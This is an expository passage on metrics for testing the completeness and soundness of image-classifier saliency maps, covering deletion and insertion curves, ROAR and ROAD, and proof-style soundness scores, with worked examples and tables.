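Masking tests, which change whole regions of a photograph at once, are the usual way to check a saliency map for coverage completeness. They require the photograph, the map, the classifier and a baseline fill to replace the hidden pixels.

### Enough evidence or all of it

The two simplest tests turn the map into a yes-or-no mask *M*. The tester picks a cut-off, say the top 20% of pixels, and sets *M* to 1 for the pixels above it and 0 for the rest. With *x* for the photograph and *b* for the fill, this gives two new images:

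x_keep = M ⊙ x + (1 − M) ⊙ b

x_remove = (1 − M) ⊙ x + M ⊙ b,

where ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. A map passes the preservation check if the classifier gives x_keep the same top class as the whole photograph. It passes the deletion check if the classifier gives x_remove a different top class. Over a collection, the result is the share of photographs that pass.

The preservation check tests whether the marked region is sufficient for the decision, and the deletion check tests whether it is necessary. In the head-or-tail example, where either part was enough, the head-only map passed the first check and failed the second. If the classifier needs both parts, a map of only one fails the first check and passes the second. A map that marks every pixel normally passes both, so a pass means little unless the tester also reports how much of the image the map marks.

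### Drop% and Increase%

A pass-or-fail result hides a lot, since the class probability can fall from 0.9 to 0.3 while the top class stays the same. *Grad-CAM++* (2017), which presents a refinement of Grad-CAM, therefore measures the change in probability. Write Yᵢ for the probability of the class on photograph *i*, and Oᵢ for its probability when the classifier sees only the photograph multiplied by its map. For *N* photographs,

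Drop% = (100 / N) × Σᵢ max(0, Yᵢ − Oᵢ) / Yᵢ

Increase% = (100 / N) × (number of photographs with Oᵢ > Yᵢ).

Suppose the probability falls from 0.80 to 0.60 for one photograph and rises from 0.50 to 0.55 for another. The first drop is 25% and the second counts as zero, so Drop%, the average, is 12.5. Increase% is 50 because the probability rose for one of the two photographs. The probability can rise because masking the image with the map may hide evidence for rival classes.

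Drop% and Increase% are graded versions of the preservation check. On ImageNet, Grad-CAM++ had a Drop% of 36.84 against 46.56 for Grad-CAM, and an Increase% of 17.05 against 13.42. The paper infers that Grad-CAM++ maps include more of what is relevant, but a map can also improve on both measures just by covering more of the photograph. *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (2021) showed this with Fake-CAM, a deliberately useless method whose maps keep practically the whole image. Because so little is hidden, the probability barely changes, and it rises nearly as often as it falls. On one classifier, Fake-CAM had a Drop% of 0.15 and an Increase% of 45.51, while Grad-CAM had 66.42 and 5.92.

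### Insertion and deletion curves

Insertion and deletion avoid choosing a single cut-off. To compute the deletion score, Petsiuk and colleagues rank the pixels from most to least important, replace the next batch with black, record the probability of the original class, and repeat until nothing is left. They plot the probability against the fraction of pixels removed and take the area under the curve. If pₖ is the probability after *k* of *n* equal steps, that area is

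D = (1/n) × Σₖ (pₖ₋₁ + pₖ) / 2, for k = 1 to n.

The lower the area, the better the map, because the probability should collapse early. Here are two invented maps of the same goldfish photograph, with five steps each:

| Pixels removed | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Map B | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

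For map A, the averages of neighbouring values are 0.70, 0.35, 0.15, 0.075 and 0.035. They add up to 1.31, and dividing by five gives a deletion score of 0.262. Map B scores 0.522 because it ranks two patches of background above the fish.

Unlike deletion, insertion starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the most important pixels first, so a larger area under the probability curve is better. Petsiuk and colleagues report these scores for a ResNet-50 classifier on ImageNet. LIME fits a simple linear model to the classifier's responses to partly hidden images, and the sliding-window method covers one square of the image at a time.

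| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| Sliding window | 0.142 | 0.662 |

The two scores give the same order here, but they reward different things. An insertion curve rises as soon as enough evidence has been added, whereas a deletion curve stays high until all the redundant evidence has been removed. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that insertion favours spread-out maps, which bring in more secondary evidence, and that deletion favours sharp ones. The paper uses this difference to explain why RISE does so well on insertion while the paper's own method leads on deletion.

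A developer can also optimize these scores directly. In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) trained a network to produce maps with good insertion and deletion scores, using a smooth approximation of sorting so that gradients could pass through it. They had the network rank regions rather than single pixels during training, partly to limit what they call pixel-level shortcut artifacts. This precaution suggests that a map can score well by exploiting quirks of the classifier, which is another reason for caution about methods fitted to their own tests, as Soft Local Completeness was.

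### Masked images look strange to the classifier

All these tests assume that the output falls because evidence was removed, but it may fall instead because the classifier has never seen photographs with blacked-out areas. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed how large this effect can be by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. The same architecture trained from scratch on the altered photographs reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed to name the object was still there, but the first classifier could not use it.

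Insertion relies more than deletion on images unlike those the classifier normally sees. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) measured how unfamiliar each masked image was by its distance from the nearest ordinary image in the classifier's internal representation. About 80% of the insertion score came from images far outside the normal range. Deletion starts from the real photograph, and most of its score usually comes from images that are not yet very strange. *Making Sense of Dependence* favors deletion for the same reason.

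### The fill can decide which method wins

Picard and colleagues also compared 11 fills, including single colours, random noise, local averages, shuffled pixels and images with scrambled frequencies. With each fill, they computed deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, using a ResNet-50. The ranking of methods by deletion score changed a great deal from one fill to another, so a researcher could pick a fill that gives a favoured method a better score. The insertion ranking was much steadier on the ResNet-50 and somewhat less steady on a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of patches.

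Insertion's stability across fills is not a strong reason to prefer it. Picard and colleagues suggest that insertion favours whichever method makes the image look normal again in the fewest steps, which may vary little with the fill. An earlier proposal was to subtract the deletion score from the insertion score to make the ranking more stable, but Picard and colleagues found that the result also depended on the fill.

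A linear classifier f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + c shows why no fill is neutral. Replacing pixel *i* with the fill bᵢ lowers the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ), which is the score that Integrated Gradients gives the pixel when it uses *b* as its baseline. Integrated Gradients therefore produces the best possible deletion order whenever its baseline matches the test's fill. Picard and colleagues prove that RISE and single-pixel occlusion are also optimal when the fill is black.

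The choice of fill affects which saliency method scores best. Suppose one pixel has weight 3 and brightness 0.2, and another has weight 1 and brightness 0.9. Blacking out the first lowers the output by 0.6 and blacking out the second lowers it by 0.9, so the second should rank higher. If the test instead darkens each pixel by 0.1, the output falls by 0.3 for the first and 0.1 for the second, so the first should rank higher, which is the order the plain gradient gives.

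Picard and colleagues make the same point by adding random noise between 0 and 1 to each pixel, and conclude that the plain gradient is then optimal. Their proof seems to have a sign reversed, because this noise brightens pixels on average, which raises the output wherever the weight is positive. The broader conclusion still holds, since the best pixel order depends only on the weights under added noise, but also on brightness under a black fill.

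A good fill should remove information and also keep the image familiar. None of the standard fills that Picard and colleagues tested did both well. For most of these fills, the classifier even predicted a class confidently when given only the fill. A generative model can paint in a plausible replacement, but this fails when the evidence is in the background. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, the generative model will replace the snow with more snow.

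Their solution is to compute a special fill for each classifier. They search for an image that sets every value in the network's second-to-last layer to zero, while keeping the strength of each spatial frequency at its average for ordinary photographs. This fill removed more information than the standard ones for a given amount of strangeness. No one has shown that it gives a truer ranking, which would be hard to do without knowing the correct maps. The FunnyBirds benchmark avoids the need for a fill by redrawing its birds without the part in question.

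### Remove and Retrain

Hooker and colleagues respond to the strangeness of masked images by making them normal. Their test, Remove and Retrain (ROAR), has four steps:

1. Compute a map for every training and test photograph.
2. Replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels in each photograph with the average colour.
3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the altered training photographs.
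4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test photographs. The lower the accuracy, the better the attribution method.

They applied it to 18 ways of computing maps on three large image collections and trained five classifiers for every altered data set. Three basic methods, Integrated Gradients, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation, did worse than removing pixels at random. Two variants that combine many noisy copies of a map, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) likewise found that Integrated Gradients did poorly in this test on small images, although its scores add up correctly.

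An artificial example shows that retraining can expose a bad ranking. Hooker and colleagues built data with 16 features, only four of them informative, and ranked the features in the worst possible order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quite quickly as features were removed, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until 75% of the features were gone and the informative ones began to be removed.

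Because ROAR retrains the network, it tests a different classifier from the one that the maps explain. The new network can learn to use evidence that the original ignored, so a map that marks everything the original used may still get a poor score. Redundant evidence causes a similar problem, because accuracy may not drop until every copy is removed. Hooker and colleagues expect a sharp fall in accuracy at some removal level to reveal such cases, but this helps only if the map ranks all the copies highly.

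The reverse test, Keep and Retrain, keeps the top-ranked pixels and replaces the rest. It showed very little difference between the saliency methods. This would be expected if a random tenth of the pixels is already enough for 63.53% accuracy, since almost any selection is then nearly sufficient for a network trained on it.

### The shape of the mask as a clue

Retraining brings a problem of its own, because the new classifier can learn from the holes. Imagine a task in which the classifier must say whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, and the test replaces it with grey. The retrained network sees a grey hole on the left, answers "left", and stays accurate, so the good map gets a bad score. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, use this example and express the general problem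 in terms of information. Write *C* for the class, *M* for the mask, x′ for the masked image and I(x′; C) for the information that x′ carries about the class. Then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′).

The test should measure the first term on the right, which is what the remaining pixels reveal once the mask is known. The second term is what the mask's shape reveals by itself. The third cancels some of the second, but it vanishes when the network can read the mask off the image, as it can with a flat grey fill.

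The leak is large in practice. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, a network given only the black-and-white masks from one attribution method reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network given the full photographs.

Rong and colleagues make removed pixels harder to spot by replacing each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. The four direct neighbours get a weight of 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12. Where neighbours have also been removed, the software solves the averaging equations for all of them together.

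They then ranked eight attribution methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.01 with a fixed fill, which means essentially no agreement, and 0.61 with the new fill. Rankings with and without retraining also became similar, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two removal orders. They therefore dropped the retraining and called the result Remove and Debias (ROAD). Testing one method took 33 seconds instead of more than an hour.

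Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a bias that ROAR and ROAD share, so agreement between the two tests does not show that either is right. They blurred saliency maps with a standard filter, which does not use the classifier and so cannot add information about it. Blurring still improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81. It may have improved the maps' ranking of the pixels by reducing noise, but that would not explain the results of their other experiment, which used no maps. They removed half of each image in a set of bird photographs, either as scattered random pixels or as one random rectangle, and then retrained the classifier. Accuracy was 71% after the scattered removal and 28% after the rectangle.

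This makes the earlier ROAR results harder to interpret. Hooker and colleagues compared each method with removing scattered random pixels, which a retrained network can easily compensate for. They also noticed that the two best-performing variants seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels. Some of the two variants' advantage may come from the compact shape of their masks, though the published experiments do not show how much.

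### Measuring sufficiency and necessity together

Since a map can be sufficient without being necessary, some recent work scores both properties. *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (Singh, Barsky and colleagues, 2026) starts from two faults in the insertion and deletion metrics. They can give two maps nearly identical scores even when one marks far more than it needs to. Deletion also penalises a map that marks real evidence when the marked region and the rest of the image are each enough for the classifier to give the right answer.

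Their metric, Minimality-Sufficiency Integration (MSI), splits the map at a threshold α. Show(marked) is the classifier's accuracy when it sees only the pixels above α, and Show(rest) is its accuracy when it sees only the others. The score is

MSI = ½ × [ Show(marked) − Show(rest) + A_show − A_hide ] − share of pixels marked.

A_show is the average accuracy as the marked pixels appear in order of importance, and A_hide is the average accuracy as they disappear. The test hides the unmarked pixels before measuring A_hide, so redundant evidence elsewhere in the image cannot keep the accuracy high. For a map that marks one of two interchangeable parts, the first difference is zero but the second can be close to 1. Such a map scores about half the maximum before the size penalty, whereas it would fail an ordinary deletion test.

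The published comparisons are between Grad-CAM and LAX, a small add-on network that Singh and colleagues trained to produce compact, sufficient maps. The "base score" is the score before the size penalty.

| Images and method | Base score | Share marked | MSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, Grad-CAM | 0.244 | 0.264 | −0.019 |
| Birds, LAX | 0.445 | 0.265 | 0.180 |
| CIFAR-10, Grad-CAM | 0.374 | 0.599 | −0.225 |
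| CIFAR-10, LAX | 0.345 | 0.337 | 0.007 |

On the bird photographs, LAX scores higher because its marked pixels separate better from the rest. On CIFAR-10, Grad-CAM has a slightly higher base score but a lower final score because of the size penalty. The formula treats one percentage point of image area as worth one point of base score, a weighting that the theory doesn't determine. If a classifier uses most of the image, an accurate map will score poorly. Singh and colleagues also recommend choosing α to maximise the final score, and they trained LAX on an approximation of the same goal, so part of its lead comes from being optimised for this measure.

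Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, take a stricter route and define sets of pixels instead of a score:

- A sufficient explanation is a set of pixels that yields the original class when the fill covers everything else.
- A necessary explanation is a set whose removal changes the class.
- A complete explanation is both sufficient and necessary.

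In each case the set must be minimal, meaning that no smaller set inside it also qualifies. A δ-complete explanation must also keep at least a fraction δ of the original confidence, and a 1-complete explanation must reproduce that confidence exactly. 1-completeness is the counterpart to Srinivas and Fleuret's requirement that one can recover the output from the map.

A sufficient set of pixels can stop being sufficient when more of the photograph appears. In one photograph of a ladybird, a small set of pixels was enough for the right class, but adding at most 20 more pixels from the same photograph changed the answer to "eft", a young newt. An explanation that passes the preservation check at one cut-off may therefore fail it at a looser one, which keeps more pixels. If sufficient sets always stayed sufficient as pixels were added, each would share at least one pixel with every necessary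 set, because otherwise one could remove the necessary set, leave the sufficient set intact, and still get the original class.

Finding the exact sets is computationally intractable, so Kelly and Chockler approximate them. Their program ranks the pixels and then, in that order, adds them to a blank canvas and removes them from the photograph. It stops when the classifier assigns the original class to the canvas with enough confidence and a different class to the photograph. To reach 1-completeness, the program adds "adjustment pixels" to the canvas until the confidence matches that for the original photograph.

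Any saliency map can supply the pixel ranking. Across three classifiers and three image collections, rankings from ReX, a causal tool from the team that ran the comparison, needed about 4% of the image on average for sufficiency, while rankings from LIME needed about 14%. Grad-CAM needed about 2,600 pixels on a ResNet-50 but more than 30,000 on a transformer. The methods were much closer for 1-completeness, with ReX needing 53% of the image, LIME 54% and Grad-CAM 59%.

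The gap between 4% and 53% shows how much the size of an explanation depends on what it has to reproduce. In a photograph of a washbasin, a tiny set of pixels produced the right label with a confidence of 0.04, compared with 0.6 for the whole photograph. A larger, δ-complete set reached 0.757, and removing it left an image that the classifier labeled a toilet seat. Matching the original 0.6 took 82% of the image, because the program had to add pixels that lowered the confidence. A map that marked only the washbasin would be complete for the label but not for the confidence.

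These definitions are exact, but they depend on what fills the removed pixels, which was a constant zero in all the experiments. Kelly and Chockler also define a stronger version in which a sufficient set must work with every fill in a chosen collection, including other photographs. Without that requirement, an explanation covering 4% of the image is tested on a picture that is 96% blank, so it may partly reflect how the classifier handles blank pictures.

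## Why completeness is paired with soundness

Hiding most of a photograph, with the hidden pixels chosen well, can make a classifier favour a label to which it gave almost no probability when it had the full photograph. Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022), in *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, show this with a ship and a bird from CIFAR-10. The classifier gives each correct label a probability of at least 0.99, and gives "cat" for the ship and "frog" for the bird at most 0.00001. Gupta and colleagues then searched for a separate mask to support each label. The masks for the correct labels had insertion scores of about 0.94 and 0.90, and the "cat" and "frog" masks scored 0.18 and 0.71 for their own labels.

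Under a preservation check, the masked bird counts as good evidence that part of the photograph caused the "frog" prediction. Every visible pixel does come from the bird photograph, but the positions of the grey pixels can also carry information. Rong and colleagues had found that retrained classifiers learn to use the shape of a mask, whereas the bird example involves no retraining. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) gives a simple example. Covering a pair of sunglasses exactly leaves a hole shaped like sunglasses, so a classifier may still recognise them.

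### A masked image as a proof

In logic, a proof system is complete if it can prove every true statement, and sound if it cannot prove a false one. Gupta and colleagues treat a saliency map as a proof of the statement that the classifier gives photograph *x* the label *a*. They use the class probability f(x, a) as the degree to which the statement is true. The strength of the proof, g(x, a, m), is the insertion score of the map *m* for that label, computed from a grey starting image instead of a blurred one.

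A method is α-complete for a photograph and label if

g(x, a, m) ≥ α × f(x, a),

and β-sound if

g(x, a, m) ≤ f(x, a) / β.

Completeness therefore sets a lower limit on the strength of the proof, and soundness sets an upper limit. Each map gets a score for both, and 1 is the best possible:

α(x, a) = min{ max(g, ε₁) / f, 1 }

β(x, a) = min{ max(f, ε₂) / g, 1 }.

The small constants ε₁ and ε₂ keep labels with negligible probability from dominating the result. Gupta and colleagues grade a whole method by taking the lowest score over the labels for each photograph and averaging these scores over the photographs.

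This completeness is the insertion score divided by the original probability, capped at 1. The cap is new, as is the requirement of a map for every label, since an ordinary insertion test needs a map only for the top label.

The soundness score depends heavily on ε₂. The "frog" mask has a soundness of 0.1/0.71, or about 0.14, if ε₂ is 0.1, but only about 0.0014 if ε₂ is 0.001. Gupta and colleagues use 0.1 in some experiments and 0.001 in others, so one cannot compare soundness scores across all their tables.

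*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (2022) takes the terms completeness and soundness from interactive proofs, in which a prover tries to convince a verifier. Merlin, the prover, sends part of an image to Arthur, a classifier that may answer "Don't know!" if the part does not settle the class. Completeness is the probability that Arthur classifies correctly from the part Merlin sends. A related paper, *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection* (2023), defines soundness as the probability that nobody can convince Arthur that a random image from outside the class belongs to it. An ordinary classifier cannot answer "Don't know!" Its softmax probabilities add up to one, so some label must get a substantial share even when the image is mostly grey, unless the classifier spreads the probability very thinly across labels. This probably makes soundness harder to achieve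 for post-hoc maps.

### The desk and the desktop computer

Gupta and colleagues give an example in which a classifier assigns an ImageNet photograph a probability of 0.67 for "desk" and 0.13 for "desktop computer". They compare masks from their own method, under both strong and weak smoothing, with masks from a method that Phang and colleagues describe in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020). Both constants are zero in this example.

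| | Strong smoothing | Weak smoothing | Phang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion score for "desk" | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Completeness for "desk" | 0.97 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Completeness for "desktop computer" | 1 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Soundness for "desk" | 1 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Soundness for "desktop computer" | 0.89 | 0.44 | 1 |

For "desk", completeness is 0.65/0.67 ≈ 0.97 for the strongly smoothed masks and 0.43/0.67 ≈ 0.64 for Phang and colleagues' masks. The weakly smoothed masks look best on this measure, with a ratio of 0.70/0.67 that is capped at 1.

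Their mask for "desktop computer", however, has an insertion score of 0.29, more than twice the 0.13 that the classifier gives that label for the full photograph. Its soundness is therefore about 0.44. The strongly smoothed mask has an insertion score of 0.15 and a soundness of 0.89. If each method is ranked by its lower soundness score across the two labels, the order is the reverse of the completeness ranking, with Phang and colleagues first and weak smoothing last.

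The perfect soundness of Phang and colleagues' masks is not much of an achievement, because their insertion scores are below the class probability for both labels and soundness penalizes only scores above it. Only the strongly smoothed masks do well on both completeness and soundness.

An unsound mask may still mark real evidence. In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) point out that a map for one class tends to give low scores to anything that counts against that class, so keeping only the top-ranked features hides the counterevidence. In their example, a hospital discharge summary implies a 55% chance that a patient will be readmitted, but dropping the word "denies" from "denies chest pain" might make the chance look like 80%. The mask for "desktop computer" could similarly show the computer and hide the desk.

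Jethani and colleagues prove that a map can exaggerate the predicted class as well as a wrong one. They prefer maps whose top features keep every class's probability close to its original value. A low soundness score can therefore come from a misleading mask shape or from missing counterevidence, and the score does not distinguish the two.

### What smoothing does

Gupta and colleagues find their masks by search. For a photograph *x* and label *a*, they look for the mask *M* that minimises

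L = E[ −log f(x̃, a) ] + λ_TV × TV(M) + λ₁ × ‖M‖₁, where x̃ = M ⊙ x + (1 − M) ⊙ x̄.

Here x̄ is a random training photograph that fills the hidden area. The first term rewards masks that keep the label's probability high, and the last keeps the mask small. TV(M) is the total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so a larger λ_TV gives a smoother mask. Searching for a coarse mask of 56 by 56 cells and enlarging it to 224 by 224 also gives a smoother mask.

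For a ResNet-18 classifier on ImageNet, using only the two most probable labels and a grey fill, the results were:

| Smoothing | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 0.19 |
| Coarse mask, enlarged | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| Total variation penalty | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Both | 0.71 | 0.75 |

Smoothing lowers completeness and raises soundness. Gupta and colleagues describe the loss of completeness as slight. That description is fair for Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, where going from weak to strong smoothing lowers completeness from 0.87 to 0.84 and raises soundness from 0.65 to 0.84. It seems too generous for the full ImageNet, where the two kinds of smoothing together reduce completeness by about a quarter.

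A small linear classifier shows why smoothing helps. Suppose four pixels contribute +5, −2, +3 and −1 to a score, and the classifier answers "yes" because the total is positive. A mask that can pick any pixels could keep only the −2 and the −1, which would support "no". If the mask must keep two neighbouring pixels, the possible totals are 3, 1 and 2, which all support "yes". Gupta and colleagues prove a general version for linear classifiers. After a random shuffle of the inputs, a sufficiently long run of neighbouring inputs will very probably support the correct answer, and no run of a suitable length will support the opposite one. The required length grows as the classifier's margin shrinks. Because the theorem concerns shuffled inputs, it is more useful for explaining the idea than for predicting what happens with real photographs.

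Designers of masking methods had justified smoothing as a way to avoid "artifacts", meaning speckled patterns that look wrong to people. Gupta and colleagues object that such patterns may still matter to the classifier. Soundness gives a reason for smoothing that does not depend on how the pattern looks to people. It may also partly justify the smoothness penalty in Soft Local Completeness.

However, Gupta and colleagues smoothed masks during a search, which restricts the patterns that the search can find. Their results are only weak evidence about blurring finished maps from methods such as Integrated Gradients. Smoothing also lowers a method's scores on the usual tests. With a grey fill, the insertion score on ImageNet was 0.92 for masks with no smoothing and 0.67 for masks with the total variation penalty. A researcher who compared only insertion scores would pick the unsmoothed masks,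 which have by far the lowest soundness.

### One map for every label

A method can also get good soundness without trying. These are some of the Imagenette results, for the worst label in each photograph:

| Map | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues, strong smoothing | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Gupta and colleagues, weak smoothing | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Phang and colleagues | 0.71 | 0.84 |
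| Blob in the centre of the image | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Random scores | 0.38 | 0.69 |

Random scores do not favour any label, so they have better soundness than the weakly smoothed masks. Phang and colleagues' method, which ties for first place on soundness, returns the same map for every label. For a photograph of elephants and zebras, its "elephant" and "zebra" masks are identical and contain both animals. Gupta and colleagues call this "cheating", though perhaps unintentional. When they made their own method reuse the top label's mask for every label, its soundness rose considerably and its completeness did not fall.

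Gupta and colleagues tested a version that had learned its masks against a pool of classifiers. Phang and colleagues explain that such masks are meant to cover every region that might matter to any hypothetical classifier. A map that is not designed to explain the specific classifier under test can therefore share the top soundness score.

Gupta and colleagues suggest also checking completeness for lower-ranked labels that the classifier gives a probability of at least 0.01. Methods that reuse one map across labels do badly on this check. *What You See is What You Classify* (2022) similarly applies the mask for one class and measures the probability of another. With RISE masks, the classifier still gave a class a high probability under another class's mask, which suggests that RISE maps separate the classes poorly. Gupta and colleagues recommend using their two scores as a sanity check alongside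 other tests, and warn against treating them as proof that a method is safe for high-risk uses.

### Soundness as precision and completeness as recall

*A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same two terms for a different comparison. In that paper, a map is sound if the features it highlights are predictive, and complete if it highlights all the predictive features.

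Let φ(F) be the amount of predictive information that the classifier gets from feature *F*, such as a pixel, and let η(F) be the score that the map gives it. Neither can be negative. *I* is the set of features with φ above zero, and *A* is the set with η above zero. Then

soundness = (sum of η over features in both A and I) / (sum of η over A)

completeness = (sum of φ over features in both A and I) / (sum of φ over I).

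Soundness is a weighted version of precision, the share of search results that are relevant, and completeness is a weighted version of recall, the share of relevant items that a search finds. Suppose a classifier gets equal amounts of information from a dog's head and tail and none from the grass. A saliency map that gives the head 6 points, the grass 2 and the tail 0 has a soundness of 0.75, because 6 of its 8 points are on a part the classifier uses, and a completeness of 0.5, because it leaves out the tail, which provides half the information.

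Li and colleagues want a test to take account of the scores' values, whereas deletion and ROAD use only their order. One map might give three features scores of 1, 2 and 3, and another might give them 1, 1.1 and 100. A deletion test would remove the features in the same order for both maps and rate them equally, although the second assigns much more importance to the third feature.

### Estimating the two scores

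Nobody knows φ for a real network, so Li and colleagues estimate the scores from accuracy. They assume that if a classifier is less accurate with one set of features than with another, the first set contains less predictive information. The ladybird photograph from Kelly and Chockler is hard to reconcile with this assumption. Revealing more of the photograph made the classifier's answer wrong, but under Li and colleagues' definitions extra pixels can never reduce the information. Such cases may not matter when accuracy is averaged over thousands of photographs, but Li and colleagues only conjecture that their assumption holds for fully trained models.

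To measure soundness, they take the following steps:

1. Show only the top 2% of pixels in each photograph and fill in the rest as ROAD does.
2. Reveal another 1% of the pixels, most important first, and measure the accuracy over all the photographs.
3. If accuracy rises by less than one percentage point, count the new pixels' scores as false attribution.
4. Subtract the false attribution from the total score of the visible pixels and divide by that total. Repeat from step 2.

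If the visible pixels have a total score of 60, and 10 of those points belong to pixels that barely improved accuracy, soundness is 50/60, or about 0.83. Li and colleagues plot soundness against accuracy to compare methods at the same accuracy.

The completeness test deletes every pixel that the saliency map scores at 0.9 or higher, fills the gaps, and measures how far the classifier's accuracy falls. It repeats this with the threshold lowered to 0.8, 0.7 and so on down to 0.1. A larger fall means that the map covered more of the predictive features.

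The soundness procedure penalizes maps that mark redundant evidence. Suppose a map marks the head and tail equally for the dog classifier that needs only one of them. Once the head is visible, revealing the tail does not improve accuracy, so the procedure counts the tail's half of the score as false. A map that marks only the head would score perfectly on soundness but do badly on completeness, as it did on the deletion check. The definitions allow a map to be perfect on both, so the conflict comes from how the procedure estimates soundness.

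### Checking the measures

Li and colleagues first tested their measures on a case where the true contribution of each input is known. They drew 1,000 samples of 200 random numbers each and classified each sample by whether its numbers added up to more than zero. They then compared the true attribution map with two altered versions of it, Remove, which leaves out some of the attribution, and Introduce, which adds some where it does not belong.

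Remove should be less complete than the true map, and Introduce should be less sound. The paper says that Remove scores higher than the true map on completeness and Introduce scores lower, yet it concludes that the measures behaved as expected. It also says that the order reverses for soundness and that Remove can reach a perfect soundness of 1, so the sentence on completeness probably swaps the two names. If so, the completeness measure ranks a map with added false attribution above the true map, which is a good reason never to report completeness by itself.

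*AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) extends this kind of check to neural networks by setting the weights by hand, because a trained network may not use the features its designers planted.

On real photographs, Li and colleagues altered maps in ways that changed the scores a lot but their order very little, such as raising or lowering every score by 0.6. They then measured the smallest distance between the result curves for the original and altered maps. This distance averaged 0.503 for completeness and 0.183 for soundness, but only 0.019 for deletion and 0.014 for ROAD. Completeness and soundness are therefore more sensitive to the scores, but this advantage is limited because the scale of a saliency map is often arbitrary. The completeness test uses fixed thresholds, so brightening a whole map can raise its result even though the map reveals nothing more about the classifier.

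### Which methods do well

Li and colleagues compared six methods on a VGG16 classifier, using 5,000 ImageNet photographs. None came first on both measures. Extremal Perturbation, which searches for a smooth mask over the most influential regions, did especially well on completeness. Grad-CAM and IBA, which limits how much information can pass through a layer inside the network, did better on soundness. Li and colleagues recommend high completeness where missing a relevant feature would do more harm, as in clinical medicine, and high soundness where false alarms would.

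Three variants of Integrated Gradients combine maps from noisy copies of the image. All three clearly improved soundness, but only SmoothGrad, which takes a plain average of the maps, improved completeness. The variants showed no clear advantage on ROAD or deletion. Accuracy drops in the completeness test were small for the whole family, at roughly 0.15 or less, even though Integrated Gradients satisfies additive completeness by construction. This may be partly because its maps have few high-scoring pixels, so little of the photograph crosses the thresholds.

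### Where the two definitions disagree

The two definitions of soundness give different results for the desk photograph. If the "desktop computer" mask marks only pixels that are evidence of a computer, Li and colleagues would call it sound, but Gupta and colleagues would call it unsound because it makes the label look more than twice as probable as it is. If a map for "desk" marks the desk first and then a patch of blank wall, Gupta and colleagues' score barely changes, because the wall hardly affects the probability, but under Li and colleagues' definition, every point given to the wall is false.

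The two definitions of completeness also differ. Under Gupta and colleagues' definition, a map that marks only the dog's head can be fully complete even if the tail alone would also have been enough, because a true statement needs only one proof. The same map misses half the evidence under Li and colleagues' definition. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026), which searches for compact masks that preserve a classifier's output, cautions that such masks are not importance maps in the usual sense.

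Other authors distinguish soundness from completeness in still other ways. Gupta and colleagues criticize existing masking tests for checking completeness but ignoring soundness. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020), a survey, concludes that most tests of attribution methods can measure soundness but none measures completeness, which it takes to mean describing the whole model. In the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a sound explanation must give the true causes of a prediction, which may include the training images, and no saliency map can show those. Kulesza and colleagues used the same two terms in a study of how people understand explanations.

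By Li and colleagues' definitions, a map that marks the whole image equally is perfectly complete because it leaves nothing out, but its soundness is only 0.1 if a tenth of the pixels are predictive. Their removal test would also show it to be complete, as long as the map is bright enough to cross the thresholds, because deleting the entire image destroys all the evidence. *Grounding Image Composition with Label-Conditioned Visual Evidence* (2026) similarly reports that deleting the full image can lower the class score more than deleting masks that agree better with human masks.

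The whole-image map scores worse on soundness under the previous definition, but it should score worse on completeness under Gupta and colleagues' framework. If their test kept all the marked pixels, the masked image would be the photograph itself, so g would equal f for every label and the map would be perfectly complete and sound. The insertion score prevents this by restoring the pixels gradually, but a map with equal scores everywhere gives no order in which to restore them. If the software breaks the ties at random, the map should do about as well as the random scores on Imagenette, which had a completeness of 0.38 and a soundness of 0.69.

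## Testing completeness with removable object parts: FunnyBirds

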